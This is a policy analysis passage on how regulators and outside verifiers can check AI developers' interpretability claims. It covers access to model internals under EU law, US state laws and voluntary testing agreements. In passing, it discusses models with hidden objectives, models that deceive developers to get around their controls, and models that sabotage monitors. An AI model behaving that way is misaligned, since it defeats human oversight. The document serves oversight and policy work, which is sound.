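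Separate reporting lines are the easiest change for a developer to make by itself. The interpretability team would send its full log, including alarms, to the executives responsible for the launch and, at the same time, to a board committee or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Those executives could then no longer decide alone whether an alarm needed further investigation. The team members would still own shares in the company. The committee might also not understand the log, so it would need its own adviser who could question an AUROC.

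A developer could adopt fixed rules and separate reporting on its own before its next release. But it can't credibly appoint its own verifier or guarantee that verifier's access, because it can withdraw anything it grants voluntarily.

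## What laws and voluntary agreements let outsiders check

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model's internals and fine a company that refuses. California and New York rely mostly on disclosure, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The British and American testing institutes depend on voluntary access, which developers can withdraw. None of these arrangements appears to require interpretability evidence.

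| Instrument | Who can demand access to internals? | What happens on refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, for itself or for experts it appoints | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody; signatories promise access to outside evaluators | The company weakens its case that it complies with the Act |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Apparently nobody | Apparently no penalty for turning an evaluator away |
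| Illinois's SB 315 | Depends on the scope of the audits | A developer that has no audit breaks the law |
| UK and US testing agreements | Nobody | The developer can release the model anyway |

### The EU's power to open a model

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The article doesn't mention interpretability, but "state of the art" could come to include it without a change in the law. Apollo Research argues that tests for loss of control already need access to a model's internals. For absence claims, a legal requirement still looks premature,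 since the available methods miss many planted faults.

The Act comes closer to addressing interpretability in Article 14, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. People who oversee these systems must be able to "correctly interpret" the output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the article sets no standard of accuracy, so a map of the words a model attended to could technically satisfy it. A developer could meet this requirement without knowing whether its model has a hidden objective.

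The power to look inside a model comes from *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether a company complies with the Act, if the company's answers to earlier information requests were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

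Publishing a false interpretability result doesn't, by itself, fall under either of these grounds. If a developer relies on a probe in the risk assessment it sends to the AI Office, the probe's quality is relevant to whether the developer assessed the risk properly. But if the probe result appears only in a blog post, the Commission would need to connect it to a systemic risk.

Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The Commission may ask for everything the developer's employees can use, and for access beyond that.

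The regulation doesn't mention activations, but it gives a right to inspect and modify a model's state while it runs, which is a fairly good description of reading activations, steering and activation patching. With the weights, experts could also compute gradients or fine-tune the model. Access to the hosting infrastructure would let them check whether the server has loaded the weights the developer's researchers studied. A developer could argue that "system state" means something narrower, and nobody appears to have tested this publicly.

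Two other provisions address problems that verifiers face under voluntary arrangements. The Commission can set minimum speeds and processing capacity, so a developer can't grant access to activations and then supply them too slowly to be useful. It can also require the developer to stop logging what the Commission does with the model, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A verifier could then use secret prompts with less risk that the developer trains its next model on them.

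Under *Article 101*, also in the European Commission's text, a company that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion. The same limit applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to information requests. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

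The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model. But the AI Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which it discusses a company's practices with them, and keeps the formal powers for when dialogue is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The regulation on access took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

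It is less clear how early the Commission can step in. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer might refuse to give the Commission access to a model it has trained but not released. But companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The regulation also allows urgent interim measures that keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an apparent infringement. The Commission therefore has some basis for acting before a release, but it would find it harder to intervene in a decision to begin training a more capable model.

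### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the chairs who drafted its safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Under Article 55 of the Act, a company that doesn't follow the Code must show the European Commission that it has another adequate way to comply.

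Apollo Research reads Appendix 3.4 of the Code, which covers the people who evaluate a model, as promising in-house evaluators adequate access, including activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate". Readings differ on Appendix 3.5, which covers independent outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two appendices together and applies the same list to outsiders. Apollo Research asks the EU for guidelines on what state-of-the-art access under Appendix 3.5 should mean, which suggests that it doesn't regard the question as settled.

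The broader reading would help verifiers but wouldn't entitle them to activations. The list gives examples of adequate access, and a developer could say that activations aren't appropriate for a particular test. A verifier could reply that if the developer cites its own probe in a risk assessment, text alone isn't adequate for checking it. But the verifier couldn't enforce that argument under the Code, and only the Commission could take it up.

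Signatories also don't need outside evaluators if they have already shown that the model is comparably safe to another one, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The first exemption could be circular for an interpretability-based claim. A company could skip outside evaluation by using its own internal probe to help show that a new model is as safe as the last one, without anyone outside having checked the probe.

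### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. A company that used no outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so.

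One provision of SB 53 bears directly on interpretability. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a company announced that a probe found no sign that its model would sabotage its monitors, although its researchers knew that the probe failed on new prompts, the attorney general could sue and might obtain the test results as evidence. But this can happen only after the company has made the statement and somebody suspects that it is false. The hypothetical company in the previous section, whose honest team understated the chance of a hidden objective, could probably rely on the good-faith exception.

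The law's incident rules also mostly concern behaviour. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. A company whose researchers find a hidden objective in a model that has never acted on it may have no incident to report.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Seth and Sankarapu write that SB 53 kept the earlier bill's concern with catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verification. SB 53 did drop the audits, but it kept civil penalties, which they mistakenly list among the things it dropped.

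New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. These are again duties to disclose, and a published framework doesn't give a verifier access to a model's activations.

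Illinois comes closest to reviving SB 1047's audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits' value for checking interpretability will depend on what the auditors examine. If a company commits in its framework to running an evaluation-awareness probe before each release, an auditor checking compliance will look for a record that the probe was run, and could work entirely from documents and interviews. An auditor who has to judge whether the probe supports the company's statements about the model would need their own activations and prompts.

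The first kind of audit could still expose an alarm that a team dismissed or a threshold that it changed after seeing the results, if the auditor asks for the complete log. But developers write their own frameworks, so a company could avoid even this check by leaving interpretability out of its framework and citing it elsewhere.

### What voluntary means

The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release with developers' permission. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, which led to fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September 2026. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the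 first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision to skip the UK tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Its launch post comes closest to an explanation. In a passage quoted in Jones's (2026) *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic wrote that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible.

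Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports a senior official saying that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic may therefore have been following the request. That doesn't fully explain the decision, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same week that the story about Mythos 5.1 was developing. Either the request came later, or the two companies treated it differently.

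Access resumed in October, after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. He was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The institute had no legal remedy when the model was withheld, and both the company and a foreign government could apparently prevent a test, although The Next Web points out that one withheld model may be an exception. The access at stake was also fairly ordinary. In its published April evaluation of Mythos Preview, the institute measured the model's hacking ability and found that it completed a 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts. If the institute can't be sure of getting a model to query,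 it is in a weak position to insist on seeing the model's activations.

CAISI, the American institute, also relies on voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024, its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Stan reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release reviews. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026) is also voluntary.

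The US government has more leverage over these companies than the British government does. In June 2026, it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Jones reports that the Department of Commerce was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. After seeing this, a company may find it hard to refuse a request for tests. But an export restriction controls who may use a model, and doesn't give officials the right to study the model's internals.

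### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu try to measure how far laws ask for assurances that nobody outside can check. For each instrument i, they compare two levels of access. A(i) is the level that the evidence the instrument accepts implicitly assumes, and V(i) is the level that independent verifiers can currently get. An audit gap exists when

V(i) < A(i)

They rank access, from lowest to highest, as behavioural, outside-the-box, grey-box, white-box and "state-embedded". They then give each instrument a colour. Green means that verifiers already have enough access. Amber means that they don't, but a protocol for controlled access could close the gap. Red means that closing the gap would take access that nobody provides at scale. They always set V(i) to the highest level that the UK institute, METR, Apollo Research and the research group FAR.AI routinely got under voluntary agreements in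 2024 and 2025, leaving out special arrangements.

The comparison has 21 rows. Seventeen are instruments that jurisdictions (at least 13 in total) adopted or strengthened after 2019. The other four are reference points: the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, a UN General Assembly resolution, the vetoed SB 1047 and the companies' own voluntary frameworks. Among the seven cases that Seth and Sankarapu discuss most, Article 55 of the AI Act is amber and SB 53 is red. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing scheme that turns principles into specific tests and questionnaires, is partly green.

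These colours are a rough guide at best. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows (Article 55, SB 53, AI Verify and China's Interim Measures on generative AI) against the legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They acknowledge that the coding is partly a judgement about what verifiers ought to be able to get, but report that their overall result holds under plausible changes to the disputed rows.

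Seth and Sankarapu's coding of SB 53 shows how much depends on interpretation. In their main table, SB 53 and Article 55 accept the same two levels of evidence, behavioural and outside-the-box. V(i) follows the same rule for both, so by their definition the colours should match. SB 53 appears to be red because they think its claims about catastrophic capabilities need grey-box or deeper evidence, as a separate diagram indicates. That view may be reasonable, but the law doesn't require such evidence. It requires a company to publish its assessment of a risk, and that requirement doesn't depend on anyone confirming the assessment.

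Ranking the levels of access on a single scale is also questionable, because two outsiders can each have access to something the other lacks. METR read internal documents for its sabotage reviews but, as far as the record shows, did not read any activations. A university group studying an open-weight model has access to the activations but not to the developer's internal documents.

The main finding of Seth and Sankarapu's May 2026 comparison holds up better than its individual colour ratings. Laws increasingly address deception and loss of control, while most outside verifiers still work with text and documents. In the EU, the gap has changed since the comparison was published. The Commission can now legally demand white-box access, so the remaining gap is between having that power and using it.

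### Getting a white-box check today

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that its new model has no hidden objective, and cites a probe that found no sign of one. The AI Office could first open a compliance dialogue and ask for the records a verifier would need to repeat the analysis. If the answers were vague, it could make a formal information request, and the developer would risk a fine if its reply were misleading. A developer with a sound result might settle the matter at this stage.

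If the answers remained insufficient, the AI Office could consult the AI Board and open an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission would then need experts who can do interpretability work. It can choose them from a standing list, if it has set one up through an open call, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it judges their independence, it has to consider their contracts with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all work with OpenAI or Anthropic, so the people with the most experience of closed models may be the hardest to appoint, though the regulation doesn't automatically exclude them. Academics who have studied open-weight models would have fewer ties, but would need time to learn the developer's tools.

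The decision requesting access should name the operations the experts need. They need to read activations on their own prompts to check a probe, and to steer the model with their own vectors to check a claim about causes. To measure how often the method misses a fault, they would have to fine-tune copies of the model. The Commission should request fine-tuning explicitly because the regulation doesn't mention it. The experts could do this work on the developer's servers with logging switched off, so the weights would never have to leave those servers.

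The Commission sets the deadline for access, but finding experts and consulting the Board also take time, and the developer could go to court. A model six weeks from release would probably be on the market before the experts finished. The AI Office could save time by preparing its list of experts and a standard access request in advance.

Regulators elsewhere have to negotiate. Apollo Research suggests that government agencies write evaluation standards into the terms on which they buy AI for high-stakes uses. For example, a defence ministry could require a bidder that cites an interpretability result to let an outside team test that result on the exact model for sale. The ministry would need no new law for this, and a developer that refused would lose the contract. However, the check would cover only developers that want the ministry's business.
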